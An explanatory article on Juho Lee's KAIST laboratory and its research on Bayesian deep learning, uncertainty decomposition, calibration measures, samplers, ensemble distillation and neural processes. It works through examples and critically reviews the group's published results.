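# Juho Lee's research group at KAIST: Bayesian deep learning, uncertainty and calibration

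## Who is Juho Lee, and what does his group mean by uncertainty?

Juho Lee is an associate professor at the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI at KAIST (the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology), where he leads the Statistical Inference and Machine Learning (SIML) laboratory. Much of the laboratory's work is in Bayesian deep learning. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight, while Bayesian deep learning keeps a probability distribution over the values consistent with the data, so that the network's predictions come with a usable measure of uncertainty.

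Lee came to neural networks from statistics. He took his PhD at Pohang University of Science and Technology (POSTECH) under Seungjin Choi and then worked as a postdoc at Oxford with François Caron. According to his Oxford profile, his thesis was on efficient inference for Bayesian nonparametric models, in which the number of parts (such as clusters in a data set) can grow with the data. He was also a research scientist at the Seoul company AITRICS before he joined KAIST. His papers listed at ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning, cover clustering and random graphs up to 2017, with a growing number on neural networks from 2018 and regular work on language models from about 2024. His later work still deals with the problem of his thesis, how to work with a probability distribution too complicated to compute exactly.

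SIML dates from 2020. In August 2026, its KAIST home page listed 18 active researchers, 16 alumni and 108 research works. A members' page hosted by KAIST in May 2026 listed one postdoc, seven PhD students and seven master's students under Lee. His stated interests in 2026 included uncertainty in large-scale models, weather forecasting, and synthetic data for models that improve themselves. Uncertainty is only part of the group's work, and the computer science bibliography dblp also lists papers on diffusion models (which generate many AI images), brain activity in fMRI scans, and filters that screen language models for harmful content.

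### The posterior and its predictions

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution p(θ) over a network's weights θ, which expresses what weights seem plausible before any data arrive. The Bayesian then multiplies the prior by p(D|θ), the probability of the training data D under those weights, and divides by a constant so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior distribution p(θ|D), the probability of each setting of the weights after seeing the data. A network whose weights have such a distribution is called a Bayesian neural network.

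To predict an outcome y for a new input x, the Bayesian then lets every setting of the weights vote, and counts each vote in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions from plausible weights, and it spreads out where those predictions differ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that with unlimited data the posterior would narrow to a single answer and this source of spread would disappear.

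Nobody can compute the integral for a network of realistic size, because it covers every combination of values for perhaps millions of weights. Researchers instead take a modest number of weight settings, run the network with each, and average the results. Methods differ mainly in how they get these settings. Some sample them randomly from an approximation to the posterior, while a deep ensemble trains several networks separately.

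### Two patients at 0.55

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a patient has some disease, and two networks are equally plausible after training. For one patient, the first network gives 0.95 and the second gives 0.15. For another patient, both give 0.55. The average is 0.55 for both patients, so a doctor who sees only the average will treat them alike.

The two cases differ, however. The first patient falls into a gap in what the model has learned, and more training data could rule out one of the two networks. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. For the second patient, both networks give close to even odds. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains however many similar cases the model learns from. The appendix to *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring something new about each case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty,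 because it changes the problem. A further blood test, for example, might separate patients who look the same in the existing record.

The usual way to put numbers on the distinction uses entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), in units called nats. It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. The total entropy of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

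entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

The last term is called the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. For the first patient, the total is H(0.55), or 0.69 nats. The two networks have entropies of 0.20 and 0.42, which average to 0.31, and the remaining 0.38 is disagreement. For the second patient, the average entropy is also 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. The disagreement term is zero whenever all hypotheses agree, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes. This term is commonly read as the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average entropy as the aleatoric part.

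*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts the equation but denies that its terms are suitable measures of the two kinds of uncertainty. One of its objections, repeated in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), is that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. For example, if every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible under a model, its total entropy is 0.69 and its average entropy is 0.50. Its disagreement is therefore 0.19, half the figure for the first patient above, even though it is hard to think of a clearer case of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach* therefore splits the variance of the outcome instead of its entropy. For the first patient, this gives 0.16 of disagreement out of a total of 0.25, and for the second, again, none.

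Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to both splits in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that people want the epistemic part to measure how much uncertainty would fall if the model could learn from endless new data. Disagreement among today's plausible networks is only an estimate of that amount, and it can be a bad one. For the second patient, two networks of the same design, trained on the same records, may both give 0.55 because the records contain no similar case. A thousand more such cases might move both networks to 0.95, so their agreement does not prove that the remaining doubt is noise. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen class of models and features.

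A large disagreement between the networks is a fairly good reason to suspect missing knowledge, at least if they were reasonable to begin with, but a small one is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Measuring whether confidence deserves belief

The entropies above describe the model's own probabilities. We can judge those probabilities only by comparing them with actual outcomes. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Accurate models are not always calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer classification errors. The fix they favoured, temperature scaling, rescales a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. This does not change accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural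 Networks* (2021) points out, so a network's calibration can improve while its accuracy stays the same.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6. If 48 answers in the first group are right, its accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. If 24 in the second group are right, its accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

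Suppose another model gives the same 100 answers, 72 of them right, but attaches a confidence of 0.72 to every one. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check, because they are the same for right and wrong answers.

Two other measures can detect the defect. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

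| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 for all | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |

The last row shows the first model after a correction that lowers every 0.9 to 0.8. This removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers has not changed. The overconfident model has a slightly better Brier score than the lazy one.

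Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone weighing a probability against the cost of a treatment needs the number itself to be right. For passing doubtful cases to a person, it is enough that the probabilities are in the right order, even if they are all somewhat too high. Withholding the first model's 40 less confident answers lowers the error rate among the rest from 28% to 20%, but the lazy model's answers can't be filtered this way.

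### An early medical test

Lee worked on this kind of abstention before his laboratory existed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018), Jay Heo, Hae Beom Lee and colleagues set out to make a network for hospital records that could decline to answer. Juho Lee, then at Oxford and AITRICS, was the fourth of seven authors. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

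They started from RETAIN, a recurrent network, which means it reads a record one time step at a time. It uses attention, computing a weight for each time step and each variable, such as heart rate or blood pressure. These weights determine how much each one contributes to the prediction, and doctors can inspect them to see what drove a result. In the original version, each weight is a single number, even when the measurement behind it is noisy or missing.

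Heo and colleagues replaced the single number with a random draw from a bell curve. The network computes the curve's centre and width from the patient's own record, so the weight on heart rate can be more certain for one patient than for another. This covers uncertainty in the input. For uncertainty about the network's weights, they used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run and approximates sampling from the posterior with little computation. The prediction is an average over many such runs, which roughly approximates the integral given earlier. A variant, UA+, also adds a noise term at the output.

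They tried the method on six yes-or-no tasks. Four used 4,000 intensive-care records from PhysioNet to predict death, a stay under three days, a cardiac condition, or recovery from surgery. The fifth was to predict pancreatic cancer from eleven years of Korean health check-ups, using data from 3,699 patients, 1,233 of whom had a diagnosis. The sixth was to predict sepsis from the first 48 hours in intensive care, using 22,395 records that included 2,624 cases.

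Calibration improved on every task. On mortality, ECE fell from 7.2% with the original RETAIN to 4.2%, on pancreatic cancer from 5.5% to 3.2% with UA+, and on sepsis from 3.1% to 1.8%. The gains in AUROC, which here compares patients with and without the condition rather than right and wrong answers, were smaller. On mortality it rose from 0.765 to 0.783, but both figures had error ranges of 0.02, so that result alone is weak evidence of an improvement. A test with more missing data gives stronger evidence. When the share of missing values in the mortality records rose from 92% to 97%, RETAIN scored 0.713 and UA+ 0.764.

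To test abstention, Heo and colleagues ran the network 30 times on each patient and measured how much the predictions varied. If the variation exceeded a chosen threshold, the output became "I don't know", and in a clinic the case would go to a doctor. They compared UA+ with a version of RETAIN that uses dropout, because plain RETAIN's predictions don't vary between runs. An appendix compares the methods at the threshold where 70% of all patients receive a correct prediction. On sepsis, UA+ was wrong for 0.17% of patients and withheld an answer for 29.83%, while RETAIN with dropout was wrong for 2.51%. On pancreatic cancer, UA+ was wrong for 14.32% and withheld an answer for 15.68%, while RETAIN with dropout was wrong for 17.54% and withheld an answer for 12.46%.

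When UA+ could abstain, about 0.2% of the answers it did give were wrong for sepsis and 17% for pancreatic cancer. This difference may be partly because sepsis was rare in the data. Answering "no sepsis" for everybody would have been right for 88% of patients, so there must have been many easy cases on which to be confident. The rival method had the same easy cases, so the comparison still holds, but 0.17% is a poor guide to what a hospital with sicker patients should expect. Many of the withheld answers would have been correct, though the paper's wording rather suggests that all of them were errors avoided. Doctors would have had to look at the withheld cases anyway.

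The kind of error a model withholds also matters. On the mortality task, UA withheld 22 predictions that would have been false negatives (patients wrongly classed as likely to survive) and 7 that would have been false positives. RETAIN with dropout withheld 14 of each. Withholding more false negatives is preferable in medicine, although these counts are small.

The reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published were favourable about the purpose, but two of the three reviewers thought the novelty limited. One objected that RETAIN was the only network tested, and added that the irregular intervals between hospital records can confound the estimate of uncertainty. The network's predictions may be uncertain for a patient whom nurses measure rarely, for reasons that have little to do with the illness. Each prediction also required 30 runs, which is far more practical for a small network on hospital records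 than for a large one.

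## How can a network keep many plausible answers at a bearable cost?

Bayes' rule, the formula for the posterior given earlier, is easy to apply to one setting of a network's weights except for the final step, which divides by a total over every possible setting. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 274,042 weights, which is tiny by modern standards, would have 2^274,042 settings to add up. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, an essay defending the approach, concedes that the space of weights may have 30 million dimensions and that its landscape is difficult to navigate.

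A fair sample of weight settings would be enough to estimate the average prediction. The most trusted way to draw one is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which moves through the space of weights like a ball rolling over hills and uses the whole training set at every step. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes running HMC across hundreds of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Even so, HMC had only scaled to networks about as large as ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, according to *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022). Lee's group works on two substitutes that need less computation. One is a sampler that uses a small part of the data at each step, and the other is an ensemble that a lighter model is trained to imitate.

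### Sampling by adding noise to training

The sampler needs a quantity that is low wherever the posterior is high. The usual choice is U(θ) = −log p(D|θ) − log p(θ), which leaves out the impossible constant. That does no harm, because the sampler only uses the slopes of U, and a constant has no slope. To save time, it estimates U from a small random batch B of the training data:

Ũ(θ) = −(|D|/|B|) log p(B|θ) − log p(θ)

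Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) then repeats one update many times:

θ ← θ − ε∇Ũ(θ) + √(2ε) z

Here ∇Ũ is the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight), ε is the step size, and z is a fresh random draw from a standard bell curve for each weight. Without the last term, this is ordinary training, and the weights settle at a low point. The noise keeps them moving. It is scaled to the step size so that, if the steps are small enough, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Copies of the weights saved along the way therefore serve as samples. With ε = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight at each step has a standard deviation of about 0.0045.

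The posterior of a neural network has many separate valleys of good settings, with ridges of bad ones between them, and a sampler taking such small steps rarely crosses a ridge. Most of its samples come from one valley and make similar predictions, so averaging them adds little. Larger steps would cross more ridges, but the match between noise and slope holds only for small steps. One compromise is a cyclical schedule, in which the sampler begins each cycle with large steps and shrinks them before saving a sample.

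### Writing each weight matrix as a product

Even the cyclical schedule often needs a great many steps to move between valleys, as Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, point out. Their own remedy, developed in Lee's group, leaves the update rule alone and changes how the weights are written down. They replace each layer's weight matrix W with a product of three matrices:

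W = PVQ

V has the same shape as W, and P and Q are square. The network can represent exactly the same functions as before, and the three matrices can be multiplied back into one after sampling.

The expansion changes the sampler's steps. Suppose a single weight is written as w = pv, and the slope of the loss with respect to w is g. Ignoring noise, the ordinary sampler moves w by −εg. In the expanded version, the slopes with respect to p and v are gv and gp, so a step moves p by −εgv and v by −εgp. Together these move w by about −εg(p² + v²). If p and v are both 2, the step is eight times as long as the ordinary one, and if both are 0.5, it is half as long. With matrices, the multiplier differs between directions, so the step also changes direction. Raising ε would only lengthen every step by the same factor.

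Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected distance between consecutive steps. The limit rises with the number of matrices in the product and with the largest singular value among them, which is the most that any of these matrices can stretch a vector. A higher limit allows longer steps but does not guarantee them, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments, where the distance between saved samples grew with the number of matrices.

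They applied the idea to stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), a method related to SGLD that gives the weights momentum, and called the result PX-SGHMC. The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the 20-layer network with 274,042 weights. They compared PX-SGHMC with SGLD, plain SGHMC, pSGLD (which adapts the step size to each weight) and SGNHT (which adjusts its friction as it runs). Each sampler produced 100 networks, saving one every 5,000 steps.

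The table gives the error rate and then the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Lower is better for both. The last three columns show results under distribution shift, on two other collections of photographs and on CIFAR-10 images damaged in 19 ways.

| Sampler | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | STL | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
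| SGLD | 15.2%, 0.477 | 25.8%, 0.772 | 32.6%, 0.928 | 30.9%, 0.913 |
| pSGLD | 15.8%, 0.501 | 27.7%, 0.812 | 33.3%, 0.958 | 31.6%, 0.938 |
| SGHMC | 13.3%, 0.422 | 23.4%, 0.698 | 30.6%, 0.868 | 29.2%, 0.871 |
| SGNHT | 13.5%, 0.425 | 23.6%, 0.705 | 30.7%, 0.873 | 29.4%, 0.877 |
| PX-SGHMC | 12.1%, 0.388 | 21.8%, 0.661 | 28.7%, 0.819 | 28.7%, 0.859 |

PX-SGHMC has the best result in every column, though on damaged images its lead over SGHMC is smaller than the variation between runs. On the ordinary test images, the fall from 0.422 to 0.388 means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct class rose from about 66% to 68%. With PX-SGHMC, the network is still vulnerable to shift, since its error rate more than doubles on STL.

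The calibration results are mixed, although the appendix claims a consistent win. At the mildest level of damage, PX-SGHMC had a slightly higher ECE than SGHMC (0.067 against 0.064). At the most severe level, where an advantage is more useful, its ECE was lower (0.084 against 0.111).

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from more varied samples. They restarted both samplers from a saved point of the 2021 HMC run and drew ten networks with each. They measured variety by ambiguity, a term from *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023). For a suitable way of averaging, an ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus their ambiguity. Ambiguity was 0.162 for SGHMC, 0.339 for PX-SGHMC and 0.347 for HMC. The individual PX-SGHMC networks were worse than SGHMC's, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.739 against 0.690, but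 their averaged prediction was much better, at 0.353 against 0.464. Wood and colleagues advise against simply maximising diversity because of this kind of trade-off.

HMC's average scored 0.381, so PX-SGHMC beat the method it was supposed to approximate. The better score is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence of a more faithful posterior.

Expanding the network adds little time or memory. The expanded network has 383,098 weights during sampling, about 40% more than the original, but 5,000 steps took 64 seconds on one graphics card instead of 61, and memory use rose by about 1%. Learning to Explore, an earlier sampler from Lee's group, uses more resources because the sampler itself has to be trained, but it still had a lower error on the harder CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 26.8% against 29.0%. Making predictions takes more computation than the expansion adds, since each prediction still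 requires running all 100 saved networks.

### Are plain ensembles already Bayesian?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that deep ensembles usually beat samplers of this kind in both accuracy and uncertainty when training time is no concern. They did not include a deep ensemble in their comparison, so their results don't show how much parameter expansion narrows that gap. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested ensembles whose members were Bayesian neural networks. Plain ensembles still did as well or better on data similar to the training data once they had enough members.

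Wilson treats deep ensembles as a form of Bayesian averaging rather than an alternative to it. Each member starts from different random weights and tends to end in a different valley of the loss, so the ensemble replaces the integral over all weights with a sum over a few good, widely separated points. A sampler that stays in one valley may collect many more points, but they are largely redundant. On this view, ensembles perform better because they approximate the Bayesian average more closely. Wilson adds that each member needs a complete training run, and that single-valley methods might be preferable for the same amount of computation.

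This is a convincing account of why ensembles work, but it makes "Bayesian" a rather loose description of them. An ensemble weights each member equally, however wide its valley, and doesn't estimate the uncertainty within a valley, as the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) notes. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that ensembles and HMC make different predictions, and that HMC generalised surprisingly poorly under distribution shift, while methods that need less computation, including ensembles, could do well. If HMC, the closest available approximation to the posterior, does poorly where ensembles do well, closeness to the posterior can't fully explain why ensembles work.

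The prior may be part of the problem. Nobody has real beliefs about the value of one weight among millions, so researchers typically use a bell curve centred on zero, largely for convenience. Wilson replies that the prior over functions is what matters. A vague prior over weights, combined with an architecture designed for images, still favours sensible functions of images, and ordinary training relies on the same built-in preferences. He adds that every alternative also makes assumptions.

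The reply shows that a convenient prior need not be absurd, but it doesn't settle how wide the bell curve should be. Kim and colleagues chose the width by search, settling on variances of 0.2 for SGLD, 0.05 for SGHMC and 0.02 for PX-SGHMC. The three samplers therefore had different priors and were not exploring the same posterior. For experiments with cropped and flipped training images, they also cut the variance of the noise to a hundredth of what the theory requires, which amounts to raising the posterior to the hundredth power. Such tuning is reasonable engineering, but it means that Bayes' rule gives little reason to trust the resulting confidence, which has to be checked against outcomes, just as an ensemble's does.

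### Teaching one network to imitate several

An ensemble's memory use grows in proportion to its number of members, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes, and so does the computation needed to run it. With distillation, the full ensemble is needed only during training. Researchers first train the ensemble, called the teacher, and then train a student that uses less memory and computation to reproduce its outputs. The simplest student copies only the teacher's average prediction, which doesn't show how much the members disagree, so it could not distinguish the two patients at 0.55 in the earlier example.

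A student can fail to learn how its teacher networks disagree, even when it has a separate part for each one. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) traced this to the training images. Large networks make almost no errors on the images they learned from, so their outputs on those images are nearly identical, and a student trained on the same images has little disagreement to copy.

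Nam and colleagues therefore altered the images slightly to make the teachers' predictions differ. They picked one teacher at random, multiplied each of its outputs by a random number, and changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the sum. This made the other teachers' predictions diverge too, whereas random noise had almost no effect. On CIFAR-100, four teachers with 146 million weights in total reached 82.5% accuracy. A student with 37 million weights reached 80.5% with ordinary distillation and 81.9% with the altered images. The altered images also raised the student's likelihood to that of an ensemble of about 3.3 networks, compared with 1.6 for ordinary distillation. Its ECE did not improve, rising from 0.021 to 0.026.

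### Drawing new members from noise

A student network with four parts can give only four predictions for each input. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small network to learn the whole distribution of the teacher's outputs for a given input, so that it can generate as many new ensemble members as needed. These outputs are logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.

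Their method, EDFM, uses flow matching, a technique for turning random noise into samples from a desired distribution. In training, it takes an image x, a vector of noise z₀, and the logits z₁ that one randomly chosen member of the teacher gives for x. It then picks a point on the straight line between them:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁, with t between 0 and 1

The small network receives z_t, t and features of the image, and learns to predict z₁ − z₀, the direction from the noise to the teacher's logits. For example, if the noise for the class "cat" is −3 and the teacher's logit is 2, the halfway point is −0.5 and the target is 5. Many lines between noise and logits pass near any one point, so the network learns their average direction. Moving noise samples along these average directions turns their distribution into approximately that of the teacher's logits.

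To draw a new member, EDFM starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Each draw took seven runs of the small network in the main image experiments. The large network that supplies the image features runs only once, however many members are drawn.

The teacher in the image experiments combined the two approaches in the dispute above. Park and colleagues trained ten networks separately and placed a bell curve around the weights of each, so the teacher covered several valleys and some of the spread within them. They found, as in 2021, that the teacher's predictions disagreed too little on the training images. The variance between predictions was 0.0018 on plain training images and 0.0436 on validation images. Blending and distorting the training images raised the variance to 0.0948, and using a separate collection of images raised it to 0.1436. EDFM kept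 improving as the variance increased, while two rival methods improved at first and then got worse.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Neg. log-likelihood | ECE | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Neg. log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.2% | 0.289 | 0.046 | 73.5% | 1.369 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary distillation | 93.1% | 0.229 | 0.020 | 76.0% | 0.965 | 0.073 |
| EDFM | 93.1% | 0.216 | 0.009 | 76.1% | 0.932 | 0.056 |
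| Real ensemble | 94.6% | 0.167 | 0.007 | 77.7% | 0.835 | 0.018 |

EDFM closes 60% of the gap in negative log-likelihood between a single network and the real ensemble on CIFAR-10, and 82% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary distillation already closes 49% and 76%, so most of the benefit comes from copying the ensemble's average. Learning the full distribution helps more with calibration, although EDFM's ECE on CIFAR-100 is still three times the ensemble's. Another method, FED, had a lower ECE there (0.028), but its accuracy was only 72.1%.

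EDFM performed fairly well on unfamiliar data. On three shifted versions of the CIFAR-10 task, its ECE was 0.034, 0.076 and 0.074, compared with 0.020, 0.066 and 0.055 for the real ensemble and at least 0.100 for a single network. It also nearly matched the ensemble at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.935 for the ensemble and 0.912 for ordinary distillation.

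The method saves a lot of time in use. On one graphics card, the image network took 1.4 milliseconds per image, so five separate networks took 7.0. The small network handled 256 members at once in 0.1 milliseconds, so one pass through the image network and seven runs of the small network take roughly 2.1 milliseconds in total. Training takes no less computation, because it still involves training the ten teachers, then the network that supplies the features, and finally the small network.

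Park and colleagues also tested EDFM on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model with 6.7 billion weights. The teacher consisted of ten fine-tuned versions of the model, with ten samples from each. The added network had only 1.6 million weights, and the tasks were three sets of four-option questions. On the hardest set, ARC-Challenge, ECE fell from 0.246 for a single model to 0.142, compared with 0.091 for the teacher. On the other two, it fell from 0.094 to 0.044 and from 0.111 to 0.046, compared with 0.026 and 0.032 for the teacher. Park and colleagues describe this as closely matching the teacher, which is generous for ARC-Challenge. The small network also had to model only four scores per question, which is far easier than representing the many answers a language model could write to an open-ended question.

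These ten versions shared one pretrained model, and Nam and Lee (2024) warn in *Ex Uno Pluria* that such fine-tuned copies often stay in the same valley. They instead make an ensemble without further training, by randomly rounding one model's weights up or down to low-precision values. With 20 such copies of an 8-billion-weight LLaMA-3 model, ECE fell from 0.160 to 0.087 and accuracy barely changed. They say the method is not Bayesian, and they did not measure its speed.

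## Can a model learn to estimate uncertainty from a handful of examples?

For each new data set, a sampler has to explore a new posterior and an ensemble has to train new members. This suits one large problem better than thousands of small ones, such as predicting the behaviour of many machines from a dozen readings each. Amortized inference does the heavy computation in advance by training a network on many small data sets, so that it learns to turn any similar data set directly into a predictive distribution. The same trained network then handles each new data set in one run, without a separate posterior computation.

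### One curve through a neural process

A neural process is a network of this kind. It receives a few known pairs of input and output, called context points, and predicts the output at other inputs, called target points. An encoder converts each context pair into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and turns the average into one summary r. A decoder combines r with a target input x* and returns the centre μ and width σ of a bell curve:

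r = h((1/n) Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ)), (μ, σ) = d(r, x*)

Here g, h and d are small networks and n is the number of context points. An average can be taken over any number of points in any order, so the same encoder accepts three points or forty, and shuffling them doesn't change the prediction.

Given the context points (−1, 0.2), (0, 0.9) and (1, 0.1), a trained network might predict 0.88 with a width of 0.15 for a target at 0.1, close to a known point. At 1.8, beyond all the known points, it might predict 0 with a width of 0.6. If the true value at 1.8 is 0.6, the log-likelihood (the log of the bell curve's density at the true value) is −0.9. With a width of 0.1, it would have been −16.6. If the true value had been exactly 0, the narrow curve would have scored 1.4 and the wide one −0.4. Training maximises the average score over many tasks, so the network learns to give narrow widths only where its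 predictions are usually close.

### Resampling the known points

The widths of the error bars describe each target separately, so they don't show that a smooth curve will be high at both 1.7 and 1.8 or low at both. To show this, the network needs to produce whole alternative curves, which represent its epistemic uncertainty. The original neural process of 2018 draws a random list of numbers from a bell curve and passes it to the decoder, so each draw gives a different curve. However, there is no particular reason why the plausible curves should all come from one bell curve.

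*Bootstrapping Neural Processes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) instead used the bootstrap, a classical method of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data. The network first draws several samples from the known points (the context), with repeats allowed, so each sample leaves out roughly a third of the points. It predicts the full context from each sample and measures its errors relative to its predicted uncertainty. It then resamples these errors, again with repeats, and adds them to its predictions to make artificial contexts. Each artificial context, combined with the real one, gives one curve, and the final prediction averages these curves.

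They trained the networks on smooth random curves and tested them on both smooth and repeating ones. The comparison used an attentive version of each network, which gives more weight to the context points most relevant to a target. On smooth curves, the bootstrap version scored 0.851 and the bell-curve version 0.842. On repeating curves, they scored −3.275 and −4.357. Lee and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar data produce larger errors on the context, which make the artificial contexts more varied and the error bars wider. The bootstrap version's score dropped less, but the typical density it gave to the true value was still about sixty times lower on repeating curves than on smooth ones.

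### Generating the data not yet seen

The bootstrap can only reuse the errors in a small context. *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2023) instead derives uncertainty from data that nobody has collected yet. It builds on the martingale posterior, which co-author Edwin Fong proposed with two other statisticians in 2021.

For example, a coin has landed heads in seven of ten tosses. Anyone who could see all future tosses would know the coin's bias, so uncertainty about the bias amounts to uncertainty about those tosses. If every bias was equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the next toss a (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 8/12, probability of heads. The procedure draws that toss at random, adds it to the record and recomputes the probability, which becomes 9/13 after a head and 8/13 after a tail. It continues for thousands of tosses and records the final share of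 heads. Over many repetitions, these shares centre on 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.13. In the limit, their distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior, even though the procedure only predicts the next toss at each step.

The method also allows other prediction rules, so nobody has to write down a prior. The rule's predictions must converge as the imagined data accumulate. They do if they form a martingale, a sequence whose next value equals the current one on average. Here the average next value is 8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13, which equals the current value of 8/12. According to *TabMGP* (2025), this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Many networks do not meet it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) cites a finding that modern transformers, the type of network behind language models, deviate from it substantially.

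Lee and colleagues therefore generate the missing data all at once, with a network designed so that the order of the generated points makes no difference. They rely on this property to guarantee that a martingale posterior exists. The steps are:

1. The encoder converts each context point into a list of numbers.
2. The generator draws random noise and mixes it with these lists, producing lists for imaginary extra points.
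3. The encoder summarises the real and imaginary points together, and the decoder turns the summary into a curve.
4. Fresh noise gives another curve, and the prediction averages five or ten of them.

Training rewards the network for predicting well from the real and imaginary points together, from the real points alone, and from the imaginary points alone. Without the last reward, the network could score well by ignoring the imaginary points. Lee and colleagues also tried generating actual inputs and outputs, as in the coin example, but the generator tended to produce meaningless ones that the decoder ignored. The version that works generates internal lists of numbers instead, so nobody can check whether they are plausible. The theory guarantees only that some posterior exists, and whether it is a good one depends on training.

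The table gives the attentive networks' log-likelihood (higher is better) on target points. The last two columns come from networks trained on simulated predator and prey populations, then tested on more simulations and on historical records of hares and lynxes from Hudson's Bay.

| Source of alternative curves | Smooth curves | Missing pixels in faces | Simulated populations | Hares and lynxes |
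|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 2.674 | 1.615 | −6.413 |
| Bell curve | 0.850 | 2.724 | 1.830 | −4.848 |
| Bootstrap | 0.846 | 2.764 | 1.797 | −3.597 |
| Martingale posterior | 0.881 | 2.833 | 1.835 | −5.073 |

The martingale version leads in the first three columns, although its lead over the bell curve on simulated populations is within the variation between runs. On smooth curves, it gave the true values about 3% more density than the bell curve did. On the real animals, it gave them less than a quarter of the density that the bootstrap version did. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between training and test data remains an open problem for the method. Their simpler martingale network, without attention, scored only 0.375 on the simulations but −3.092 on the real records, so fitting the training tasks closely did not help on the real records.

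### One model for inputs of different sizes

A more basic limit of all these networks is that their first layer takes a fixed number of inputs, so a network trained on problems with two inputs can't take a third. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension Agnostic Neural Processes*, removed this limit by treating each number in a data point as a separate item. Their model, DANP, multiplies each number by a learned list of weights and adds a code for its position, such as second input or first output. Attention then lets the items influence one another. DANP averages the input items into a list of fixed length, however many inputs there were, but keeps the output items separate so that each gets its own prediction. For a target point, it uses zeros in place of the unknown outputs.

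Without the position codes, the score on smooth functions of two inputs fell from 0.373 to −0.395, because the network could no longer tell one input from another.

Lee and colleagues trained DANP on functions of two, three and four inputs, then tested it on functions of one input without further training. It scored 0.826, compared with 0.921 for a DANP trained directly on one input. After further training on 160 one-input tasks it reached 0.893, while five older models scored −0.365 or less. But the older models had been trained only on two-input functions, so DANP's more varied training may explain part of the difference. The same caveat applies to a test on tuning the settings of machine learning programs, in which DANP found better values than rival models for problems with 6, 9, 10 and 16 settings. DANP had trained on problems with two, three and eight settings, while the rivals had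 trained on two and then briefly on the new sizes.

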